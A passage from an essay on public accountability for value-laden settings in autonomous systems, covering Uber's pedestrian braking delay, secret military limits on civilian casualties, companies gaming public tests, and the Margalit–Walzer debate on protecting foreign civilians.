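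A useful record is specific enough for people put at a disadvantage by the choice to say what they would change. A pedestrian could read Uber's record and ask for a half-second pause or no pause at all. If a company filled in the form with phrases like "balances safety and comfort", the pedestrian would have nothing specific to challenge.

### Secrecy and gaming

Armed forces have a serious reason to keep some settings secret. An enemy commander who learns that the limit is 15 civilian deaths can shelter among 16 civilians, so publishing the current limit could put more people in danger. But this doesn't justify hiding everything. An army could show the number to a parliamentary committee, publish old limits, and report how many civilian deaths it expected and how many it later found.

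Companies have weaker reasons for secrecy, but some are legitimate. Chan accepts that training details may be commercially valuable and that a list of monitoring signals could help people evade the safeguards. A user who knew which words trigger an alert could avoid them. OpenAI can still explain who may receive an alert and what it will contain, as it does for trusted contacts.

A developer could also game a public test by training a model on its conversations, getting a high score without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. Independent testers could prevent this by keeping some of their questions secret. A harder problem, raised by Chan, is that pressure to prove compliance could lead companies to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. If a company promises only to "act with care", outsiders will rarely be able to show that it broke its promise. A score should therefore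 count for little unless the company's rules set priorities between conflicting aims.

### People who cannot object

None of these methods gives much protection to people near a military target, who usually can't vote, sue or learn of an attack in advance. Their own government is often the attacker's enemy, and it may not care about them either.

Others can object on behalf of civilians at risk from strikes. Groups like Airwars collect evidence after attacks, and the ICRC privately raises violations with armies. The Pentagon's civilian-protection teams could question a target before a strike, which made them the closest thing people in a place like Minab had to a representative. The Pentagon was able to cut most of those teams because the people they protected had no power over its budget. A law requiring such teams and letting them delay a strike would be harder to undo, though it would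 slow some legitimate attacks.

In 2009, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer suggested a test that doesn't depend on hearing from the people at risk. They argued that an army should take as much care around foreign civilians as it would around its own citizens. An army that allows 15 bystander deaths in a strike on a low-ranking fighter abroad could ask whether it would bomb him in an apartment block in its own capital.

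Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, whose views Margalit and Walzer were criticising, replied that a state has stronger duties to its own people, including its soldiers. That could justify some difference, particularly when greater care would put soldiers' lives at risk. It is a much weaker justification for a high limit for an air strike on a man at home with his family, where the attacker would often lose only time by waiting for a better moment.
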